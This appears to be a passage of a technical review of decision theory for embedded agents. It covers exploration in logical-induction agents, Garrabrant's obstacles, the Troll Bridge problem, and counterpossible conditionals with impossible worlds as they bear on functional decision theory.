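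Agents that learn about themselves can fall into the same trap. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that assign probabilities to whole universes, each of which includes the agent itself. Such an agent treats its own acts as evidence about which universe it is in. If it is convinced that departing from its usual behaviour would mean it is in a low-reward universe, it won't do so, and never finds out whether it was right. Random exploration could solve this problem, but Meulemans and colleagues warn that it can be unsafe.

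Even without such a conviction, a positive probability for every act does not guarantee good estimates. *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) examines a version of AIXI that predicts its own acts along with its observations and gives every possible history a positive probability. In the test environment, the agent's reward is the number it chooses, 0 or 1, which should be easy to learn. But for some sequences of acts, the agent's confidence in the right reward keeps falling short of certainty by a fixed amount, however long it learns. This is limited evidence against the repair, because an adversary chooses the acts, and Wyeth and Hutter don't know whether the agent would ever choose such a sequence itself. They also show that rescaling the agent's probabilities to add up to one removes the failure in deterministic environments.

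### Agents built on logical induction

Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical sentences that nobody has yet proved or disproved. It works like a market. Traders buy and sell contracts that pay 1 if a given sentence is true, and the prices serve as probabilities. The central requirement in *Logical Induction* (2016) is roughly that no efficient betting strategy can exploit these prices. An agent can use the market to predict its own acts, because what a fixed program will output is a mathematical question. But logical induction does not include a rule for choosing acts, so a designer has to add one.

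In *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory*, Garrabrant tries the obvious rule for an agent that chooses each day between a five, with a utility of 0.5, and a ten, with a utility of 1. The agent takes the five if its expected utility conditional on taking the five is higher than its expected utility conditional on taking the ten, and otherwise takes the ten. Garrabrant's first obstacle is that the agent may take the five every day.

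Suppose one trader starts with most of the market's money. It bets that the agent will get 0.5 if it takes the five and 0 if it takes the ten. The other traders are too poor to move the prices, so the agent takes the five. The bet on the five is accurate, and the bet on the ten is void because the agent did not take the ten. The trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day.

With epsilon-exploration, the agent takes the ten whenever the market gives that a probability below ε. The trader's bet on the ten then sometimes counts, and the trader loses money because the ten yields 1. In the long run, the agent takes the ten on all but a fraction ε of days.

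One commenter suggested that the designer could instead give other traders enough money to keep the market's probability for each act above ε, without making the agent take the act. Sam Eisenstat, another researcher, replied that this wouldn't work, because the rich trader loses money only if the agent takes the ten.

cousin_it suspected that the fault lay in the approximation, since modal UDT manages without a separate chicken rule. Eisenstat agreed that ideas from provability logic would solve this particular example. The market would have to give probability 1 to whatever had been proved and respect the basic rules of logic. But the point of using logical induction is to handle decisions whose payoffs the agent cannot prove, and he thought that those would need new ideas. He also defended the use of an improbably rich trader. The market's behaviour is hard to analyse precisely, so theorists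 often have to consider the worst case. The example therefore shows that the simple rule offers no guarantee, but not that a typical market would mislead the agent.

### Exploration that the agent cannot foresee

Demski and Garrabrant add that epsilon-exploration works only if the agent cannot predict when it is about to explore. If it explores on every thousandth day, for example, the rich trader can place its misleading bets only on the other days. The agent never takes the ten on those days, so the bets are always void, and what the agent learns on the thousandth day doesn't carry over. The rule that triggers exploration when an act's probability falls below ε meets this condition, because the agent explores just when it is most confident that it won't.

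An agent that gives every act a small probability keeps taking bad acts. If it makes 10,000 decisions a day and explores in one out of a thousand, it explores about ten times a day, and a single disastrous act could ruin it. In his talk, Garrabrant agreed that the method is "pretty awful" but called it "the best thing we have right now" for spurious counterfactuals.

Garrabrant explained in reply to a question that simply shrinking ε at some easily computed rate as the agent learns does not work. Suppose that ε is 1/n on day n, and consider only days 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. One trader bets that the ten is worthless on those days. Another buys contracts on "the agent takes the ten" to keep that sentence's probability just above ε, so that the agent never explores. If this second trader needs one contract each time, it loses about 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + …, which never exceeds 1, so it can prevent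 exploration on those days forever. With a constant ε, its losses would grow without limit and it would run out of money.

The agent can still explore on a shrinking share of days if it is designed to explore infinitely often within every set of days that a fast program can pick out. *A Difficulty With Density-Zero Exploration* raises a problem for the proof when the agent learns only much later whether it explored, though according to an update to the post, reasonably prompt feedback on some of the days is enough. Exploring less often doesn't make exploration safe, because an agent that explores infinitely often will eventually try a fatal option if it has one.

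### Acts that pay only as exceptions

Even harmless exploration can mislead an agent. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent applying for a job as a security guard. The interviewer can read its source code and wants someone who would not steal. An unpredictable theft might benefit the agent, because the interviewer may not foresee it or may not think a single anomaly is worth punishing. But an agent whose policy is to steal will not get the job. By exploring, the agent learns what happens when it steals unexpectedly, which is a poor guide to what would happen if stealing were its policy.

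Garrabrant's version uses the two bills. The agent's utility is

(A + 100 × P(A = 5)) / 1000,

where A is the bill it takes and P(A = 5) is the market's probability that it takes the five. The agent therefore earns a little more by taking the ten, but much more if the market expects it to take the five. This is a form of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has the same information as the agent. With ε at 0.01, the utilities are:

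| What the agent usually takes | Utility if it takes the five | Utility if it takes the ten |
|---|---|---|
| The five | 0.104 | 0.109 |
| The ten | 0.006 | 0.011 |

An agent that usually takes the five gets slightly more whenever it explores the ten, so it learns to take the ten. The market comes to predict this, and the agent's utility falls from 0.104 to 0.011. For the same reason, such an agent learns to defect in a Prisoner's Dilemma against an opponent that tries to imitate it. Whether this is a mistake depends on one's view of Newcomb's problem. A causal decision theorist would say the agent was right to take the ten, while an evidential decision theorist would say it lost most of its reward because its method of learning about the ten broke the link between its act and the prediction.

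If the predictor can also predict the exploration, this failure disappears, because the agent gets the large reward whenever it explores the five. Garrabrant's second obstacle remains. Suppose the agent sees a random bit that the predictor does not see. If the bit is 1, the agent receives a large reward to the extent that the predictor expects it to take the five when the bit is 0. The best plan is to take the five on 0 and the ten on 1, which gives an average utility of 0.0575 on the same payoff scale, compared with 0.010 for always taking the ten.

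Exploration leads the agent to the worse plan. When the bit is 0, the agent loses 0.005 by taking the five and gets no reward for it. When the bit is 1, nothing it does affects what it would have done if the bit had been 0. An updateless agent could choose the whole plan using its beliefs from before it saw the bit. But theorists don't know how to do this with logical induction, whose beliefs don't come from a fixed prior that the agent could return to. Garrabrant thinks the problem is common, since people with no secret often act as they would if they had one, so that their behaviour gives nothing away.

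### Learning with fewer mistakes

People learn about many acts without trying them. A commenter on Garrabrant's talk noted that nobody needs to dive into a sewer to check whether doing so brings a reward. People assume that the world follows simple rules and extrapolate from what they have seen. An agent that makes the same assumption can explore less, but it relies on the assumption for every act it never tries.

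At the talk, Stuart Armstrong suggested Thompson sampling, in which an agent picks a hypothesis at random, in proportion to its probability, and acts as if it were true. The agent then tends to try acts that would be best under some plausible hypothesis, instead of choosing acts at random. But if the agent is nearly certain that the ten is worthless, it will hardly ever act on a hypothesis in which the ten has value.

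*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, 2023) requires a rational agent to test, infinitely often, every hypothesis that it can compute efficiently, however improbable it thinks the hypothesis is. The agent must then follow the hypotheses whose predictions of high rewards come true. If a hypothesis predicts a reward of 10 for taking the ten, the agent eventually takes it and gets 10, even if a rival hypothesis predicts that the ten is worthless. This directly addresses low values that are never corrected because they keep the agent from trying the act, but the agent still has to act on predictions that may be false. It also learns only how the environment responds to an act taken as a test, which is little help if, as in the Troll Bridge problem, a troll punishes the agent for exploring.

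## The Troll Bridge problem

In the Troll Bridge problem, an agent refuses a safe and profitable act because it has proved that the act would end in disaster. The agent must cross a river. Wading is worth 0 and crossing the bridge is worth 10, but a troll will blow up the bridge, for a utility of −10, if and only if the agent crosses it for a bad reason. Sam Eisenstat found the results, and Demski wrote them up in *Troll Bridge*.

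What counts as a bad reason depends on the agent. For a proof-based agent it is an inconsistent logic, because from a contradiction the agent could prove that any act at all is a good idea. The utilities are then:

| What the agent does | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
| Crosses the bridge | 10 | −10 |
| Wades | 0 | 0 |

If PA is consistent, as nearly all mathematicians believe, a program that simply crosses gets 10.

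### The proof that the bridge will explode

Demski's agent is a form of modal UDT that wades by default. It searches from the highest utility down, so it already avoids the harmful spurious proofs in the five-and-ten problem. Let B be the sentence "if the agent crosses, the utility is −10". The argument runs inside PA:

1. Suppose that PA proves B, and that the agent crosses.
2. PA proves that wading yields 0, so the agent crosses only if PA has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
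3. PA has then proved two different utilities for crossing, so it proves that the agent does not cross.
4. It follows vacuously that crossing yields 10. PA can verify that it has this proof, and the agent's code makes the agent cross when such a proof exists. So PA also proves that the agent crosses, and PA is inconsistent.
5. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the utility is −10.
6. So if PA proves B, B is true. PA can carry out all of this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves B.

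The agent wades. (Demski's write-up makes the two suppositions in the opposite order and applies Löb's theorem while still supposing that the agent crosses. A reader objected that this isn't valid in general. The order above avoids the problem.)

B is not vacuous in the way "the ten yields 0" was, because PA does not prove that the agent wades. But as in Fallenstein's problem, the agent takes the risky action only in non-standard models in which PA is inconsistent, and the bridge explodes in all of them.

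Demski accepts this agent's decision to wade. It acts only on proofs, and it can't prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. He objects that the agent is certain that crossing would lead to an explosion, when it should be unsure, and that it reasons as if walking onto a bridge could make arithmetic inconsistent.

One commenter pointed out that the argument fails if the agent crosses by default. Demski replied that this doesn't help much, since nobody knows how to choose the right default in advance. He also suggested changing the troll so that it blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses by default. The agent then no longer seems to control PA's consistency, but it still uses a circular argument to decide against crossing. He had not checked the proof for that variant in detail.

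### The smoking lesion

Demski compares the agent's reasoning with the smoking lesion problem, a standard objection to evidential decision theory. In this problem, a lesion makes people inclined to smoke and also gives them cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. An evidential agent that enjoys smoking still refuses to smoke, because smoking would be evidence that it has the lesion.

| | Smoking lesion | Troll Bridge |
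|---|---|---|
| Hidden fault | a lesion | an inconsistent logic |
| Act the fault leads to | smoking | crossing |
| Harm the fault causes | cancer | an explosion |

Both agents evaluate an act by adding it to what they know and working out what follows, as if they had observed themselves doing it. Demski now thinks of Troll Bridge as "the real smoking lesion", since he was never satisfied with the original set-up. But he doesn't expect the analogy to persuade anyone until an actual evidential agent fails on Troll Bridge.

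### An agent that can weigh the risk

The probabilistic version has an agent whose probabilities respect logic: it gives probability one to whatever it can prove and zero to whatever it can refute. It follows three instructions, in order:

- If crossing has probability zero, cross.
- If not crossing has probability zero, don't cross.
- Otherwise take the act with the higher expected utility, and wade if they are equal.

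The first two instructions are the chicken rule in probabilistic form. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the first instruction.

Suppose again that B is provable and that the agent crosses. The agent is certain of B, so it expects −10 from crossing and 0 from wading. Since crossing didn't look better, the agent must have crossed because of the first instruction, so the bridge explodes and B is true. This proves that if B is provable, then B is true. By Löb's theorem, B is therefore provable, and the agent wades.

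The argument uses the −10 only to establish that crossing looks worse than wading. An explosion with a utility of −0.000001 would have the same effect. Suppose an agent facing that smaller loss could weigh the risk normally, with probability p of an explosion if it crosses. Its expected utility from crossing would be 10(1 − p) − 0.000001p, which is positive unless p is above about 0.9999999, so almost any doubt about the explosion would be enough reason to cross.

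The agent's doubts about its own logic never enter the calculation. It gives crossing some positive probability, and because it is certain of B, all of that probability belongs to cases in which the bridge explodes. Conditioning on crossing divides by that same probability, so it doesn't matter how rare those cases are, just as the rarity of cosmic rays didn't matter for the agent that took the ten only when damaged.

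This failure is worse than the purely logical one because this agent, unlike one that acts only on proofs, is designed to take calculated risks. Yet it gives up 10 to avoid a loss of a millionth. If it had crossed because it expected more from crossing, the troll would have let it cross.

Demski argues that the problem also applies to realistic agents, which don't know every logical truth. Such an agent might think the bridge is 99% likely to be safe and cross, but the argument requires only that it respect the proofs it finds and eventually find this one. When a commenter objected that a real agent's search is limited, Demski, like Flint, cited Critch's bounded theorem. He conceded that the argument then needs further assumptions, since a limited search might never find the right proof.

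### Crossing safely and then stopping

In this version, the troll also blows up the bridge whenever the agent crosses as a random exploration, since the agent is then not crossing because it is a good idea. Exploring now and then therefore doesn't let the agent see that the bridge can hold.

Suppose the agent faces many bridges and has a proof that crossing one of them yields −10. If it crosses that bridge anyway, it is either exploring or following the instruction for acts with probability zero, and the bridge explodes in both cases. A proof that crossing yields −10 would therefore guarantee that crossing yields −10, so by Löb's theorem the agent can prove that it does.

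Demski reports, without giving the derivation, that an exploring agent built on logical induction eventually stops crossing too. It may cross successfully for a long time, reliably getting 10 and apparently learning that the bridge is safe, before it finds the proof and stops. The earlier successes don't prevent this, because the probability that logical induction assigns to a proved sentence goes to 1, and the proof is about a bridge the agent has not crossed yet. After that, the agent crosses only when it explores, and those crossings all end in explosions, consistent with the proof.

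An ordinary reinforcement learner, which explores but proves nothing about itself, can also fail to cross if the troll punishes exploration. Every exploratory crossing is punished, so it learns to stay away. Demski doesn't count this as a real Troll Bridge, because the outcome depends on the learner's initial estimate of the bridge, whereas the logical agent refuses to cross whatever it believed at first. If the learner's estimate starts high enough, it crosses on purpose, gets 10, and keeps crossing.

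The troll could instead punish every crossing that a record of successful crossings doesn't support. No learner could then begin such a record, so all of them would fail. But their reaction would be no more mistaken than that of someone who keeps his hand out of a fire after being burned every time. In the original problem, by contrast, it strongly seems that the agent could just cross safely.

### Short proofs as a test of real consequences

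Eisenstat first devised the problem, without the bridge or the troll, to refute Garrabrant's informal conjecture about which conditionals describe real consequences. The conjecture was that B is a real consequence of A if "A implies B" has a short proof while "A implies not B" has only a much longer one, or none. This fits the simplest version of the two bills, where the genuine proofs are very short.

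The counterexample, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, has two acts. Act 2 pays 5. Act 1 pays 10 if PA is consistent and 0 if it isn't. The agent takes act 1 if PA proves that act 1 pays 10, and otherwise takes act 2. PA can then prove that act 1 pays 0:

1. Suppose the agent takes act 1 and gets something other than 0. Then it gets 10, and PA is consistent.
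2. Since the agent took act 1, its search succeeded, so PA proves that act 1 pays 10. PA can verify this proof, and therefore proves that the agent takes act 1.
3. PA thus proves that the agent gets 10, and so that PA is consistent. By Gödel's second theorem, only an inconsistent PA could prove this, which contradicts line 1.

PA doesn't prove the opposite, because in a model where PA is inconsistent, the agent's search succeeds trivially, and the agent takes act 1 and gets 0. According to the conjecture, getting 0 and the inconsistency of PA are therefore both real consequences of act 1. Most people would expect the agent to get 10 if it took act 1. Even someone unsure whether PA is consistent should hesitate to be certain that the agent would get 0.

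The problem is the inference in line 2 from the act back to the successful search that caused it. This is logically valid, but the post calls it "causally backwards". In a causal model, one predicts an act's effects by cutting the links between the act and its causes and following only the links forward from the act. The post concludes that nobody yet has a good analogue of that operation for logical facts.

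When the agent searches only for proofs up to length n, the answer that seems wrong has a short proof and the answer that seems right has a long, vacuous one, which is the reverse of what the conjecture predicts. The proof that act 1 yields 0 is still short, since its length grows only logarithmically with n. No proof within the limit can show that act 1 yields 10, because the agent would find it and take act 1. PA can prove this with a longer proof that runs through the agent's whole search, shows that the agent takes act 2, and concludes vacuously that act 1 yields 10.

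### Whether the agent is making a mistake

Some readers of *Troll Bridge* think the proof-based agent is sane. As one of them explains it, the agent reasons that if it crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea. It would then have proved its own consistency, which would make it inconsistent, and the bridge would blow up, so it should not cross.

Demski replied with a chess example. Suppose a player sees that she can expose her queen and force checkmate in four moves. She reflects that only poor players expose their queens and that a poor player would bungle the next four moves, so she decides not to try. She has treated the move as evidence about her skill before working out whether the move is good. When pressed, Demski conceded that it is fine to expect further mistakes after a move that looks bad for other reasons. He still rejects calling a move bad only because mistakes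 would follow it, and expecting the mistakes only because the move is bad. He could imagine deciding that the proof-based agent's reasoning is acceptable, since its inability to prove the bridge safe gives it an independent reason not to cross. This defence is hard to extend to the probabilistic agent, which has no such reason and whose certainty comes from the circular argument alone.

A related dispute is about what the agent controls. One commenter wrote a speech in the agent's defence, arguing that even a ball controls whether PA is consistent, in the sense that PA would be inconsistent if the ball both stopped and kept rolling. In the same sense, so does an agent that does what its source code rules out. Demski replied that an agent using PA can prove that the ball won't do both, because it is sure that the world is consistent even though it is unsure whether PA is. Another reader thought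 that the agent has the direction of control wrong, since its logic determines its act and not the reverse, which agrees with the diagnosis in the counterexample. He added that an onlooker should believe B. Someone who knew the agent's code and saw it step onto the bridge should expect an explosion, but the agent shouldn't use that inference to decide whether to step.

Demski thinks the case against proof-based decision theory depends almost entirely on this point. Some of its supporters tell him that the agent can reasonably regard PA's consistency as under its control here. On that view, the agent has no bad reasoning for the troll to punish, and the problem is unfair.

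*Musings on Exploration* calls the problem unfair for a different reason. A troll can be tuned to defeat almost any method of learning by trial. It can blow up the bridge when the agent crosses as a random experiment, or when the agent crosses because of a large bonus for acts that would teach it something. Even a person might never learn to cross if the bridge exploded whenever she thought, "I feel like doing something unusual". The post first exempts Thompson sampling, which has no separate exploration step, but after an objection its author agreed that a troll could punish crossing whenever it isn't the act the agent ranks highest. Agents learn what causes what by experimenting, so the post argues that we shouldn't demand good performance where a troll punishes experiments.

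That seems right about exploring agents, and it explains why the reinforcement learner's failure is uninteresting. It is less convincing about the probabilistic agent, because the troll punishes that agent only for following an instruction that a consistent agent never has to follow, and crossing for the expected 10 would have been safe.

### What passing would require

In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), Demski asks for an agent that crosses while fully respecting logic, so that it still becomes certain of whatever it proves. This rules out some easy solutions. For example, with a suitable set of traders, a logical inductor can cross if a cap on the traders' bets keeps a newly found proof from moving the price all the way to certainty. Demski finds such looseness "worryingly unprincipled". Every general consideration about good beliefs favours tightening the agent's logic, but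 doing so here makes the decision much worse.

Another suggestion was for the agent to stop thinking about the bridge before it reaches the proof, or to erase the proof afterwards. But the proof is short, and an agent's early conclusions tend to be poor, so it would have to stop before it had learned anything reliable. An agent that erases the proof must also remember enough not to repeat the same reasoning, so it doesn't fully return to its earlier state.

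Eisenstat presented Troll Bridge as an argument for a broad kind of causal decision theory, in which an agent's expectations about what an act would lead to need not be calculated from conditional probabilities. The agent can be certain of B and still expect 10 from crossing, so the argument against crossing fails at its first step. Demski objects that if these expectations differ from the conditional ones, a bookmaker can offer the agent a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. Eisenstat came to accept this objection.

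Demski proposes that the conditional and counterfactual expectations should agree in every situation that actually arises, without either being calculated from the other. Suppose both expectations for crossing are 10. If the agent had a proof of B, its conditional expectation would fall to −10, but its counterfactual expectation could stay at 10. It would then cross because crossing looked good, the troll would do nothing, and the agent would get 10. A proof of B would therefore not make B true, so Löb's theorem could not be used to prove B. Since no proof of B turns up, the conditional expectation also stays at 10, and the bookmaker has no gap to exploit. A troll could punish any gap between the two expectations, but it would then be punishing every agent that decides differently from an evidential agent. Evidential agents don't cross either, so no agent could cross, and failing to cross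 would no longer seem like a mistake.

This shows that such an agent is possible in principle, but Demski had not constructed one. The agreement would have to come from learning, with many safe crossings teaching the agent to expect 10. One possible method is to add a new kind of contract to the logical-induction market. The contract pays out only if the agent crosses and is otherwise refunded. In the existing market, a proof of B makes "the agent crosses and is safe" worthless, which lowers the conditional price. A trader who used the new contract to bet on an explosion would profit only if the agent crossed and the bridge blew up, so a proof alone would not have to move the price. Demski admitted that this "sounds like a huge hack".

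A commenter doubted that separating the two expectations is enough. If the agent takes its counterfactuals from some system X instead of PA, the troll can blow up the bridge when X is inconsistent, and the same proof works in X. Demski answered that X can be too weak for the proof, but agreed that a learning system might come to believe something like PA on its own and become vulnerable again. Even his own market might fail with the wrong initial distribution of money among its traders. He described his aim as "making the definition of rational agent broad enough that crossing is permissible", and said he had no proposal for ruling out the agent that refuses to cross.

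The same discussion raised the possibility that a learning agent with good enough guarantees doesn't need an answer. The example was infra-Bayesianism, a theory of learning from hypotheses that describe only part of the world. If such a hypothesis is true, the agent should eventually do about as well as the hypothesis implies it can. Demski found it plausible that such an agent would handle Troll Bridge well by discarding any hypothesis that kept it off the bridge. He didn't claim that safety research needs a deeper solution, but a very capable learner would presumably develop logical reasoning internally, and its designers might still want to know how that reasoning handles the proof. One of the theory's developers suggested studying the problem in an infra-Bayesian version of provability logic, but did not know what the result would be.

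## Conditionals with impossible antecedents

Demski's proposal for the Troll Bridge problem requires the agent to have expectations about acts without calculating those expectations from proofs or conditional probabilities. In the late 1960s and early 1970s, Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis developed a standard philosophical theory of what would happen if something were so. In this theory, "if A were so, C would be so" is true when C holds in all the nearest worlds where A holds. A world is a complete way things could have been, and the nearest ones differ from the actual world only as much as A requires.

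*Williamson on Counterpossibles* (Berto, French et al., 2017) uses the example "If it hadn't snowed last night, then John's train wouldn't have been late". To evaluate it, we consider worlds without the snow but with the same timetable and driver. The conditional is true if the train is on time in all of them. Worlds where the driver also oversleeps don't count, because they differ from ours more than they need to.

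The Stalnaker-Lewis theory works for a person who takes a five-dollar bill but could have taken a ten. In the nearest worlds where she takes the ten, she gets ten dollars, so "if she took the ten, she would get nothing" is false. But if a deterministic program takes the five, "the program takes the ten" is a mathematical falsehood and holds in no possible world. Every conditional with that antecedent is then vacuously true, including "if it took the ten, it would get nothing" and "if it took the ten, it would get a million". Replacing the material conditional with the Stalnaker-Lewis one therefore helps with acts that an agent could take but does not take, and not with acts that the agent's own code rules out.

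### Whether all counterpossibles are true

A counterpossible is a counterfactual whose antecedent is impossible. Vacuists, including Lewis, hold that all counterpossibles are true, a view Timothy Williamson has defended at length. His *Counterpossibles in Semantics and Metaphysics* starts with the sentences "If whales were fish, they would behave differently" and "If whales were fish, they would behave just as they do." Whales are by nature mammals, so presumably they could not have been fish. If so, both sentences are true on the standard theory, although they sound like alternatives.

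Vacuism also follows from Williamson's view of necessity, on which a truth is necessary if and only if it would hold whatever else were so. Torza (2026), in *Does Williamson’s Suppositional Heuristic Have a Problem with Counterpossibles?*, sets out the proof. Let A be impossible:

1. Not-A is necessary, so it would hold whatever were so. In particular, if A were so, not-A would be so.
2. Trivially, if A were so, A would be so.
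3. If several things would be so given A, then whatever follows logically from them would also be so.
4. Everything follows from A and not-A together. So if A were so, anything at all would be so.

Berto and colleagues reject the rule in line 3, under which any contradiction leads to any other. For example, if 2 were both equal and not equal to 3, it would be both raining and not raining. They think this is wrong because we can suppose something impossible without supposing all its logical consequences. They keep the rule for possible suppositions, so ordinary reasoning about trains is unaffected.

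Their evidence against vacuism is that some counterpossibles seem false. Daniel Nolan's best-known example concerns the philosopher Thomas Hobbes, who tried to square the circle, a construction that is impossible with ruler and compass. Compare two conditionals:

- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, sick children in the mountains of South America would have cared.
- If Hobbes had secretly squared the circle, those children would not have cared.

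The first seems false, since the children would never have heard about it.

Scientists also rely on conditionals that may turn out to be counterpossibles. Computer scientists say that if P equalled NP, much of the internet's encryption would fail. P equals NP if computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check, and nobody knows whether they can. Soares and Fallenstein point out that the claim about encryption would still seem right after a proof that P does not equal NP. Vacuists would then also have to accept that if P equalled NP, the encryption would be safe.

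Williamson argues that such intuitions are mistaken. People usually evaluate "if A were so, B would be so" by supposing A and asking whether B holds under that supposition. Once they accept that the children would not have cared, they reject the claim that the children would have cared. This habit is reliable when the supposition is possible, but according to Williamson it gives wrong answers when the supposition is impossible.

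Torza argues that the habit need not go wrong there. Williamson's argument assumes that people refuse to accept two inconsistent statements under any supposition. If they did, they would misjudge every necessary truth. For example, "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is necessary, because both are names for Venus. Williamson's method for checking this is to ask whether it would hold whatever were the case, including if Hesperus were not Phosphorus. Under that supposition, people who refused to accept inconsistent statements would accept "Hesperus is not Phosphorus" and reject "Hesperus is Phosphorus", so they would wrongly conclude that the identity is not necessary.

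Torza suggests that people refuse inconsistent pairs only when the supposition is consistent. Someone who supposes that a figure is a round square accepts both that it is round and that it is square. This is compatible with vacuism, because people with this more limited habit need not reject either sentence about Hobbes. But most people still reject the first one, so vacuists need another explanation of why.

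### Adding impossible worlds

Non-vacuists usually keep the rule about nearest worlds and add worlds where impossible things happen. In Berto and colleagues' version, a possible world obeys classical logic, while an impossible world is only a list of the sentences that hold there. It can be any list, including one with both A and not-A, or one with "A and B" but without A. If the nearest world where A holds is an impossible one where B does not hold, then "if A were so, B would be so" is false. Berto and colleagues also require every possible world to be nearer than any impossible one, so impossible worlds never affect conditionals with possible antecedents.

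| Conditional | Antecedent false but possible | Antecedent impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Material | true | true |
| Stalnaker-Lewis | depends on the nearest possible worlds | true |
| With impossible worlds | depends on the nearest possible worlds | depends on the nearest impossible worlds |

Williamson objects that non-vacuists cannot account for proofs by contradiction. To show that there is no largest prime, a mathematician might say that if p were the largest prime, p! + 1 would be prime, because no prime up to p divides it. It would also be composite, because it is larger than p. Since no number is both, there is no largest prime. This last step is still valid when impossible worlds are allowed. Non-vacuists have more difficulty making the two conditionals true, because an impossible world with a largest prime need not obey the rest of arithmetic. They can require the nearest such worlds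 to keep the arithmetic that the proof uses, but this is an extra assumption. Williamson admits that mathematicians could give the proof without counterfactuals.

Huang and Wen (2026), in *Stratified Counterpossible Logic*, try to impose some rules on impossible worlds. Gold has atomic number 79, and on a common view it could not have had any other. "If gold had atomic number 50, it would still be a metal" is then about an impossible world, and if such worlds follow no rules, nothing guarantees that gold is a metal there. Huang and Wen distinguish worlds that violate only metaphysical necessities, such as gold's atomic number, from worlds that violate logic itself. Classical logic still applies to the first kind, so one can still reason about gold with a different atomic number.

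Their basic system still allows vacuous truth, because the function that selects the relevant worlds for each supposition may select none. A second system, SCP1, requires the function to always select at least one.

If an ordinary program does not take the ten, the axioms of arithmetic refute "the program takes the ten", though logic alone does not. A world where the program takes the ten can therefore obey logic, but it must break at least one of those axioms. SCP1 doesn't determine which axiom fails or how much the program gets. An agent with a halting oracle can take acts it does not actually take in non-standard models of PA, which keep all the axioms, but Fallenstein's problem showed that those models can be a poor guide to payoffs.

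Whichever side is right about English, an agent can't compare its options using conditionals that are all true, so decision theory needs a conditional more like the non-vacuists'. However, Berto and colleagues' conditions on impossible worlds, like Popper's axioms for conditional probability, don't determine the payoff of an option the program can't take. All of their conditions hold in a model where the program gets 10 in the nearest world where it takes the ten, and also in a model where it gets nothing there.

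### Changing what an algorithm returns

Causal decision theory might seem to let a deterministic agent avoid counterpossibles. After causal surgery, which cuts an act off from its causes, the robot's arm picks up the ten even though the program still returns "five". This would be a physical miracle but not a logical contradiction.

Soares and Fallenstein reject this method because the same program may be running elsewhere. Suppose an agent plays a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself. Each gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 3 and a lone cooperator gets 0. Causal surgery changes the agent's act but not the copy's. If the copy cooperates with probability p, cooperating is worth 2p and defecting is worth 2p + 1. The agent and its copy therefore both defect, and each gets 1. Many causal decision theorists accept this result. Soares and Fallenstein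 object that the calculation relies on cases where identical programs act differently. They would change the output of the shared algorithm instead, which gives 2 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. But the algorithm has only one actual output, so evaluating the other one requires a counterpossible.

Their first formalisation is a graph with a node for the algorithm and arrows from it to both players' acts. To evaluate an act, one sets that node to the act and follows the arrows to the resulting utility. MIRI's functional decision theory uses the same kind of intervention. Its agent considers what the world would be like if the function it computes returned b instead of a, with every decision that depends on that function changed accordingly.

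Someone has to supply the graph, because a detailed model of the world contains transistors or molecules but nothing labelled "algorithm". That person must recognise when two machines run the same algorithm, even if one program is in a different language or has been deliberately scrambled. Partial copies are harder still. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that does the same as the agent 80% of the time and the opposite otherwise. The choice of graph determines what the agent does. If the graph includes this dependence, cooperating is worth 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, and defecting is worth 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 3 = 1.4. If the graph treats the opponent as independent, defecting is better by 1.

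The graph also needs a rule for how a change in one algorithm affects others. An opponent might use a rough model of the agent that contains none of its code, and it is unclear whether changing the agent's output should change that model's prediction. Impossible worlds don't settle such questions, even for exact copies. In Berto and colleagues' semantics, a thing with two names can differ from itself under an impossible supposition. If the Morning Star were not the Evening Star, modern astronomy would be badly mistaken, whereas if the Morning Star were not the Morning Star, logic would be mistaken. Similarly, supposing that "the agent's algorithm" returns "defect" does not guarantee that "the copy's algorithm" does too, although both names refer to the same algorithm.

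Soares and Fallenstein's second formalisation is the proof search from the five-and-ten problem, in the version that starts with the best outcome. It needs no graph, because a proof about the environment's code covers any copies of the agent in that code. When it plays against its copy, the agent first looks for a proof that some act yields 3 and finds none. It then proves that cooperating yields 2, and cooperates.

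But this method uses material conditionals, and so depends on the agent's search to prevent spurious proofs. It also works poorly in random environments, where no act provably leads to one outcome. An agent that maximised expected utility there would have to condition on its algorithm returning something it doesn't return, which has probability zero. Soares and Fallenstein ask which laws of logic an algorithm would break by returning something it doesn't return, and how this would affect other algorithms. They are not sure these questions are meaningful.

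Even genuine proofs can lead this agent to a poor result. In a game that Slepnev described, a human and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player gets the number of dollars they wrote, and otherwise neither gets anything. The human has heard that the agent is a powerful predictor, so she writes 9 and expects it to settle for 1. The agent predicts the 9 and proves that 1 is its best reply. Soares and Fallenstein find it unsatisfactory that better prediction can harm an agent.

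In *My Current Take on Counterfactuals*, Demski describes a view on which no graph or procedure is uniquely correct. Counterfactuals might need only a few axioms, just as the axioms of probability require a person's beliefs to fit together but do not dictate what to believe about the weather. The most permissive version Demski considers has one basic axiom: if the agent believes that act B would lead to A, and it does B, then A must happen. An agent can therefore test its beliefs about an act only by taking it. Demski thinks this version is too permissive because it leaves the agent vulnerable to the bookmaker from the Troll Bridge discussion.

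### Comparing provable implication with causal models

Another way to assess a conditional is to compare it with counterfactuals in causal models, which theorists understand well. In 1998 David Galles and Judea Pearl stated three properties of such counterfactuals. Let "x gives y" mean, in a causal model, that setting x by surgery results in y. The corresponding claim in arithmetic is that PA proves "if x, then y". The properties are:

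- **Effectiveness:** x gives x.
- **Composition:** if x gives w, then x gives y exactly when x and w together give y.
- **Reversibility:** if x and w together give y, and x and y together give w, then x gives y.

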